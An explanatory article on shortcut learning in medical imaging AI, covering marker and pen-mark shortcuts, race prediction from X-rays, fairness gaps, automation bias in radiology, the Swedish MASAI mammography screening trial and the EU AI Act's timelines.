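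Because saliency maps can be misleading, the researchers also altered the X-rays directly. They swapped the markers on X-rays of a COVID-19 patient and an uninfected patient. A marker only shows which side of the body is which, so it should not affect a diagnosis, but the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%. In another X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where shoulders tended to appear in the COVID-19 collection, and the estimate rose from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120. Changing 1,000 random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. In these examples, the network was clearly over-sensitive to the marker and to the patient's position.

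The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, according to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the researchers worked. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, used networks that each detect one specific shortcut. It found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public dataset built by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals, one of which was the source of the Spanish COVID-19 X-rays. This is consistent with the poor results of the Spanish-trained network, because DeGrave and colleagues had added X-rays of uninfected patients from another collection, and their network could use cues other than sharpness and contrast.

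### Pen marks around a mole

Doctors sometimes mark the skin around a mole with a surgical pen. The mark doesn't change the mole, so adding one directly tests whether an irrelevant alteration affects a diagnosis. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues ran this test on a network that distinguished harmless moles from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. According to *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, the network rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when there were marks next to them, and its specificity (the share of harmless cases it correctly identified as harmless) fell significantly. Such a fall could lead to unnecessary operations.

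The network may have learned to associate pen marks with melanoma because of doctors' habits. If doctors mostly mark moles that already worry them, pen marks will be more common in pictures of melanoma. This association could exist in many hospitals, unlike the one involving marker styles in the COVID-19 collections.

The melanoma study that reports Winkler's result kept pictures with pen marks in its own data. Its network only had to distinguish melanomas that had grown into deeper skin from those that had not, and all of them needed removal. The researchers thought the marks were probably less of a problem for this task, but acknowledged that doctors might outline the more suspicious melanomas more often.

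### Networks that identify a patient's race

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, studied a cue that nobody has been able to find, unlike markers and pen strokes, which are easy to see once someone points them out. They trained networks to predict from medical images whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They define race as a social category and note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. Radiologists generally assume that they can't identify race from a scan, but the study did not test whether they can.

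The networks identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on new chest X-rays from the collection used in training, and 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from other collections. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans, X-rays of the hand and neck, and mammograms, though less accurately.

Gichoya and colleagues then degraded the chest X-rays. High-pass filtering, which keeps only fine detail, eventually produced images that the team's radiologists could not recognise as X-rays, but networks trained on these images still predicted race well. Only very strong blurring substantially lowered the networks' performance. Shrinking the X-rays to 160 × 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 × 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. In a separate test, added noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blur lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. The information therefore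 seems to be in both coarse and fine detail, so a filter that removed it would probably make the X-ray useless for diagnosis.

### Explanations that Gichoya and colleagues tested

To test possible explanations, the researchers gave a model only the suspected factor, such as body-mass index, and checked whether that was enough to predict race. They also removed the factor from the images and checked whether a network could still predict race.

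| What the model received | Suspected factor | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index only | Body size | 0.55 |
| Breast density only | Breast tissue | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | Breast tissue and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses only | Different rates of disease | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size | All of these together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Average brightness of the tissue | Overall brightness | 0.50 |
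| X-rays with no signs of disease | Different rates of disease | 0.94 |
| X-rays without the brightest areas | Bone density | 0.94–0.96 |

The first six rows show that these factors alone predict race poorly, and the last two show that networks still predict it well when disease or the brightest bone is absent. Networks were also about equally accurate for men and women and for different age groups. If the cue came from the accumulated physical effects of stress or hard work, we might expect it to be clearer in older people.

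The cue was spread across the chest X-ray, and networks used information from both the lungs and the area around them. Covering any one of nine squares of the image made little difference, and in most cases a single square was nearly as useful as the whole image.

The networks still performed well when the researchers used images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, and when they tested the networks on X-rays from other collections. This is evidence against equipment differences, another plausible explanation because hospitals with different scanners may serve different populations. The cue is therefore quite different from the hospital markers in the pneumonia study.

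The tests don't rule out every version of these explanations. Body-mass index is a single number, and an X-ray shows far more about the shape of a body. The researchers removed bone by limiting the brightness of the picture, which may have left some bone visible. In one experiment, they trained a network on data in which disease was equally common in each group, and its AUC was only 0.75. Disease may matter more than the other tests suggest, or the balanced dataset may have been too small to train a good network. Gichoya and colleagues accept that several factors together could explain part of the result, but they could not identify any feature of the images that accounts for it.

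*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested networks on ultrasound videos of the heart and found a different result from the one for chest X-rays. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well between institutions. The experiments suggested that the networks were predicting other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data. Standard heart measurements vary little with race, so heart ultrasound may contain less information about it than a chest X-ray does.

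Earlier work by Jabbour and colleagues on 1,296 chest X-rays found a much weaker effect, with an AUC of 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues think this may be because most of that network had been trained on other collections and only its last layers were adjusted. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn race or ethnicity from the values of vital signs alone, without images.

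### Unequal error rates

Networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, but they don't necessarily treat patients differently because of it. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found that chest X-ray networks wrongly labelled Black patients and women as healthy more often than White patients and men. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the two findings are connected.

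The researchers trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital for tasks such as detecting an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They used the numbers inside each network to predict patients' age, race and sex, much as the linear probe predicted the number of legs on an animal. The more accurate these predictions were, the more demographic information the network had encoded.

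The researchers also measured how unequally each network treated two groups of patients, A and B:

$$\text{fairness gap} = \left|\frac{\text{ill patients missed in A}}{\text{all ill patients in A}} - \frac{\text{ill patients missed in B}}{\text{all ill patients in B}}\right|$$

If a network misses 30 of 100 ill patients in one group and 10 of 100 in the other, the gap is 20 percentage points. The largest gaps, of up to 30 points, were between age groups.

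Networks that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in identifying patients with no disease, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. These correlations don't prove that the networks used the information. Stronger evidence comes from training methods that correct for it, for example by penalising a network when a second network can predict a patient's group from the first one's internal numbers. Some of these methods nearly closed the gap on new X-rays from the Boston hospital, with little loss of overall performance.

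Gichoya and colleagues had warned that removing information about race from medical images might be impossible. The Boston results are compatible with this, because the correction changes what the network extracts from the image, not the image itself.

However, networks with smaller fairness gaps were often less well calibrated, meaning that their stated risks matched the actual rates of disease less closely. When a well-calibrated network gives patients a 30% chance of illness, about 30% of them are ill. As the gap in missed diagnoses between groups shrank, the difference in calibration between them tended to grow. Equalising the groups can also make a network perform worse for everyone.

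### Why a correction may not hold elsewhere

Yang and colleagues next tested the Boston networks on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks that performed better overall in Boston generally did better elsewhere too, but fairness carried over less consistently. In detecting fluid around the lungs, networks with small gaps between age groups in Boston also had small gaps elsewhere (a correlation of 0.98). In detecting a collapsed lung, networks with smaller gaps between groups defined by both sex and race in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere (−0.50). Of the 16 combinations of task and patient group, five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one.

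A correction adjusts a network to one hospital's patients, scanners and disease rates, and moving the network to another hospital can affect some groups more than others. In one example, a network was trained on X-rays from Stanford to identify patients with no disease. At Stanford, the rates at which it wrongly labelled ill women and ill men as healthy differed by only about 0.1 percentage points. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 points for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points, which the Stanford results could not have revealed.

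A hospital often has to choose a network before anyone has tested it on local patients. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing one from the Boston results alone, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and patient group. Choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information led, on average, to smaller gaps between patient groups in the outside datasets than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. The evidence is weaker for race than for age and sex because only the Boston and Stanford collections recorded race.

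### Which cues survive a test at another hospital

A cue that radiologists don't use may still be a valid sign of disease. Gichoya and colleagues mention networks that predicted whether people smoke from photographs of the retina. If smoking changes the retina in a way that doctors have not noticed, the change should also appear in patients at other hospitals. The style of a marker, by contrast, predicted COVID-19 only because researchers had combined two particular collections. Testing a network on images from elsewhere can distinguish the two kinds of cue, because the disease stays the same while the markers, scanners and procedures change. A network that relies on a cue created by how the images were collected should do worse on the new images, as the COVID-19 networks did.

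The cue for race in chest X-rays passes this test, so it is not a quirk of one hospital. This makes it a valid cue for predicting race, but does not show that race is a valid cue for a disease. Yang and colleagues point out that a network should take a demographic characteristic into account when it directly affects the risk of a disease, as sex does for breast cancer. But race may be linked to a disease only indirectly, for example through poverty, and such a link can vary between places and over time.

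Testing at other hospitals can also mislead in both directions. A valid cue may seem to fail because the new hospital has sicker patients or because the hospitals label their images differently, as Mount Sinai and NIH did. Some shortcuts also work in many hospitals, so testing may not expose them. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapsed lung. It might pass a test at any hospital where patients have already had treatment, then miss untreated patients in an emergency department. DeGrave and colleagues found differences in patients' positions in both of their datasets, so even the AUC of 0.76 may partly reflect shortcuts.

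Researchers can detect such shortcuts by altering only the suspected cue, as they did with the markers and pen marks, or by testing the network on patients who lack it, such as those without a chest tube. Both methods require someone to suspect the cue first, and automated checks may help with this. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) introduces free tools that look for problems in large collections of X-rays before training and suggest images for people to examine. The paper also notes that shortcuts aren't limited to particular network designs and that adding more data doesn't necessarily remove them. This matters for newer and larger medical models because most of the chest X-ray experiments described here used DenseNet-121, a CNN from 2017.

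Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to estimate, without outside data, how well a model will work elsewhere. This could help developers who have only one hospital's images, but an estimate of overall performance might not reveal a change that affects mainly one group, such as the change in the Stanford network's errors for women. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, did not require developers to test their models on outside data. They recommend that hospitals keep monitoring a model after they start using it, both overall and for each group of patients.

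## Breast screening with AI

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have regular mammograms (breast X-rays). In Europe, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Research on AI in breast screening ranges from how networks respond to altered mammograms to how many cancers doctors later find in women whose screening result was normal. This makes breast screening a good case for studying whether a network must use the same cues as doctors before a hospital can rely on it.

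### Radiologists and networks on blurred mammograms

In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2022), Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues gave ten radiologists 720 screening examinations at nine levels of blur, ranging from none to enough to weaken any detail finer than about 4 millimetres. Each radiologist read each examination once, at a randomly chosen level, and judged whether either breast contained cancer. Five copies of a network trained on sharp mammograms judged every examination at all nine levels.

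The researchers analysed two types of lesion separately. Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks, and radiologists often have to zoom in to see them. Soft tissue lesions, such as masses and distortions of the surrounding tissue, usually cover a larger area.

Some mammograms are harder than others, and some radiologists suspect cancer more readily. To separate the effect of blur from these differences, Makino and colleagues modelled the probability that reader $r$ reports cancer in breast $n$ as

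$$P = \sigma(b_g + \mu_n + \gamma_{s,g} + \nu_{r,g})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The term $b_g$ depends on the type of lesion, $\mu_n$ on the individual breast and $\nu_{r,g}$ on the reader's tendencies with that type of lesion. The effect of blur level $s$ is $\gamma_{s,g}$. If the other three terms add up to 1 and blur has no effect, the probability is 73%. If $\gamma_{s,g}$ is −1, the probability falls to 50%. The researchers also measured how well the predictions separated breasts with cancer from those without.

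Blur made both radiologists and networks worse at detecting microcalcifications, so both needed fine detail, but this result doesn't show whether they used the same detail. For soft tissue lesions, blur barely affected the radiologists, but it made the networks less confident and less able to separate the two groups. The networks must therefore have relied on fine detail that the radiologists ignored.

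Makino and colleagues trained new copies of the networks on blurred mammograms. These copies separated soft tissue cancers from other cases about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp mammograms, so they could do this without the fine detail that blurring removes. Ordinary training had apparently made the networks rely on that detail because it was predictive, even though cues that survive blurring were available. For microcalcifications, strong blurring still reduced performance after retraining, so the specks probably contain information found nowhere else in the image.

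Seven radiologists then marked up to three suspicious regions in each view of the breast, and the researchers blurred only the inside or only the outside of these regions. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the outside disturbed the networks about as much as blurring the whole picture, while blurring the inside disturbed them less. Part of the difference may arise because the outside covers most of the picture. But the networks were clearly using detail outside the marked regions. The experiment can't show whether this detail is a real sign of disease spread through the tissue or a trace of how the hospital took the image, like the cues that revealed the hospital in chest X-rays.

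The soft tissue result also depends on only about 30 malignant lesions. Radiologists made roughly 33 readings of them in total at each level of blur, so the study could have missed a small effect of blur on people.

### Why the two types of lesion need separate results

An average over all lesions can hide such a difference. Suppose that on sharp mammograms, radiologists and networks each detect 80 of 100 cancers with microcalcifications and 80 of 100 soft tissue cancers. The table shows invented results for blurred mammograms.

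| | Microcalcifications detected | Soft tissue cancers detected | Total out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| Networks | 65 | 65 | 130 |

The separate columns show that blur affects people and networks differently, but the totals hide this because both fall from 160 to 130. When Makino and colleagues merged the two types in their real data, radiologists and networks also looked about equally robust. They describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

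Choosing the groups takes medical knowledge and compromise. Masses and tissue distortions also differ from each other, but the set included only four malignant distortions, too few to analyse separately.

### When different mistakes help

A network that uses different cues from radiologists may miss different cancers, which can be an advantage. Suppose two readers each miss 20 of 100 cancers, and the hospital investigates whenever either of them is suspicious. If their errors are independent (an error consistency of 0), both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the cancers. If they miss exactly the same ones (an error consistency of 1), the pair still misses 20%.

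Recalling a woman for more tests whenever either reader suspects cancer also adds false alarms. If each reader wrongly suspects 5 of 100 healthy women, the pair will suspect nearly 10 of them if their errors are independent, but only 5 if their errors are identical. Screening programmes therefore often send disputed cases to two radiologists, who decide together whether to recall the woman.

In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested such pairs on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. They used 13 methods to train networks on labels that people had supplied, including the incorrect ones. Every network was more accurate than the individual people, who labelled about 82% of the photographs correctly.

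They first calculated how often at least one member of a pair was right, which is the highest accuracy that any way of combining the two answers could achieve. One network was right on 85.0% of the pictures by itself. Adding a person raised this to 95.8%, while adding the best partner among the other networks raised it only to 92.3%, although that partner was about 8 percentage points more accurate than the person. The person and the network shared some mistakes, but the two networks shared far more. The person and the network were both wrong on 4.2% of the pictures, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors were independent. The two networks were both wrong on 7.7%, compared with an expected 1.5%.

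In practice nobody knows in advance which member of the pair is right, so Liu and colleagues tried a simple rule that uses the partner's answer when the network's confidence is low. This raised the most accurate network from 90.0% to 92.7% when the partner was a person, and to 91.1% when it was another network. The person helped more despite being less accurate than the second network, though the gain was much smaller than the theoretical maximum.

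These figures don't apply directly to mammograms. Networks trained on correct labels are nearly perfect on CIFAR-10, so a person's help would barely improve their accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found that pictures hard for people tended to be hard for networks, so a radiologist and a network will probably both miss some of the faintest cancers.

### When the AI is wrong

The calculation for independent readers assumes that neither knows the other's answer. A radiologist who sees the AI's suggestion may change their mind to match it, and then the pair loses the benefit of two opinions. People's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over their own correct judgement is called automation bias.

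In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose a suggested grade for each mammogram, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

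| Radiologists' experience | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The least experienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

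The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The two columns compare different mammograms, not reading with and without AI, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the results cannot be applied directly to practice because the system was simulated. The radiologists in the experiment also received bad advice often, since 30% of the suggestions were wrong.

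In a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, ten readers judged 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the tool had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less closely when using the tool. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, is apparently a summary of the same experiment and gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

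False alarms had the opposite effect. Among women with a healthy breast that the tool had marked, the share whom readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The readers seem to have found it easier to dismiss wrong marks than to notice missing ones. They may instead have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain both changes. Their results on the 26 cancers that the tool did mark would help to show which explanation is right.

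By contrast, false AI marks misled some readers in a study of brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that inexperienced readers rated 63% of certain scans as normal without AI, but only 23% when the AI had wrongly marked a bulge in an artery. Very experienced readers didn't change their ratings. The study was small, with nine readers and 20 cases.

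Even a strong automation bias doesn't necessarily make AI harmful overall, because the AI may help radiologists find the cancers it does detect. Suppose a tool misses 10 of 100 cancers, and the lack of a warning lowers a radiologist's detection rate on those ten from 71% to 39%. The radiologist then misses about three more cancers, which the tool offsets if it raises detection by about four percentage points on the other 90. If the tool misses 35 of 100, as in the July study, the required gain is about 17 points. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas.

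The Radiological Society of North America reports that Dratsch has proposed safeguards that include showing the probability of each suggestion, teaching users how the system reaches its results, and making sure that radiologists feel accountable for their own decisions. A probability helps only if it is well calibrated, and many networks in earlier experiments were very confident when they were wrong.

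### The MASAI trial

Reader experiments use test sets with a far higher proportion of cancers than real screening, where only a few women in every thousand have cancer. To find out what happens to patients, researchers in Sweden ran a randomised trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design and first results for all participants.

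Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden had mammograms. A computer assigned half of them to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. For the other half, reading worked like this:

1. A commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
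3. The radiologist could see the score from the start, but the software hid its marks on suspicious areas. The radiologist read the images first and then turned the marks on.
4. Radiologists had instructions to recall women with the very highest scores, except where the finding was obviously a false alarm.
5. Radiologists, not the software, made every decision to recall a woman.

Hiding the marks gives the radiologist a chance to form an opinion before seeing the AI's. The researchers deliberately showed the score before the radiologist had formed an opinion, because they wanted radiologists to be more alert with high-risk examinations and less inclined to raise false alarms with low-risk ones.

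| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Cancer detection rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the number of false alarms hardly changed. Radiologists often overruled the software, recalling only 38.9% of the women in its highest risk group.

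Hernström and colleagues point out that how AI is used may matter as much as the software. In two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, adding AI to a single radiologist raised detection by only 4–5% compared with two radiologists. In a Swedish study reported by AuntMinnie, AI replaced one of the two radiologists and read independently. The radiologist and AI did about as well as two radiologists and raised fewer false alarms overall.

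Detecting more cancers can lead to needless treatment, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Most of the additional cancers in MASAI were invasive, meaning they had grown into surrounding tissue, and these were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Another 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. None of the increase was in the least aggressive grade of the main in situ type, but nine cases were of the intermediate grade, some of which may not have needed treatment.

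With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31, compared with 40 without it), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The lower number found could easily be chance, but it is a reason to follow this type separately, since an overall rise could hide a fall in one group.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Readers missed some of these cancers, and others grew quickly after the mammogram. Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because detecting additional harmless cancers would not reduce their number.

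Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they could. The trial therefore shows that interval cancers did not become much more common when radiologists did 44% fewer readings, but not that they became rarer, although Lund University's headline includes the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases".

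Gommers and colleagues also report higher sensitivity with AI, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, a statistically significant difference. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, detected at screening or in the interval, that screening detected:

$$\frac{338}{338 + 82} = 80.5\% \qquad \frac{262}{262 + 93} = 73.8\%$$

Each additional cancer detected raises this measure, even a harmless one, so it can rise without any benefit to patients. Screening with AI detected 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Standard screening might have found many of the other 65 in the next round, in which case the women gained an earlier diagnosis. Some might never have caused harm, and some of the difference may be chance. The number and stage of cancers found at the next screening would help distinguish these explanations.

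There were also fewer of the more serious interval cancers with AI, including 38 large ones compared with 48 without it, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes compared with 59. The researchers present these counts as descriptive, not as a statistical test. Neither paper reports deaths from breast cancer.

Automation bias could lead a single radiologist who sees a low score to read less carefully and miss a cancer that the software also missed. If this had happened often, interval cancers should have increased, and they didn't. The trial can't rule out that it sometimes happened, though, because better detection elsewhere could have offset the missed cancers.

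### Other scanners, populations and readers

Makino and colleagues studied research networks, not Transpara, so their results don't show whether Transpara also relies on detail that radiologists ignore. MASAI doesn't show this either, but it does show that one combination of software, radiologists and rules worked in one place. A hospital can use that evidence without knowing which cues the software relies on, though the evidence applies only to the system and conditions tested.

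The trial tested only one version of one AI system, on mammograms from one manufacturer's machines. If the software depends partly on fine detail, another manufacturer's image processing could change that detail in ways a radiologist wouldn't notice. Performance might then drop, and the trial provides no evidence that it wouldn't.

The Swedish programme invites women from the age of 40 and recalls few of them by international standards, so the effect on false alarms might differ elsewhere. The researchers didn't record participants' race or ethnicity, so nobody can compare error rates between groups. Up to 35% of the women invited had an immigrant background, which suggests some ethnic diversity.

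Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had read screening mammograms for more than five years, and 11 read over 5,000 examinations a year. Less experienced readers were more easily misled in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, so a clinic that relied on them might get worse results. An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women found a 20% rise in detection, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the later figure of 29% may reflect growing familiarity with the software. If growing trust explains part of the increase, it could also make radiologists slower to notice when an update or a new scanner makes the software worse.

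### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose, including when errors or faults occur. Article 14 requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, staying aware of automation bias and being able to override the output. Neither article requires a system to use the same cues as a doctor.

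These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. It postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, and the law firm Cooley lists medical devices among these products. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for selecting job applicants, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the Omnibus clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market.

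Lund University reports that many Swedish regions and other parts of Europe have already begun to use AI in breast screening. The software has to meet the EU's existing rules for medical devices, but the AI Act's requirements on robustness and human oversight won't apply to it until August 2028.
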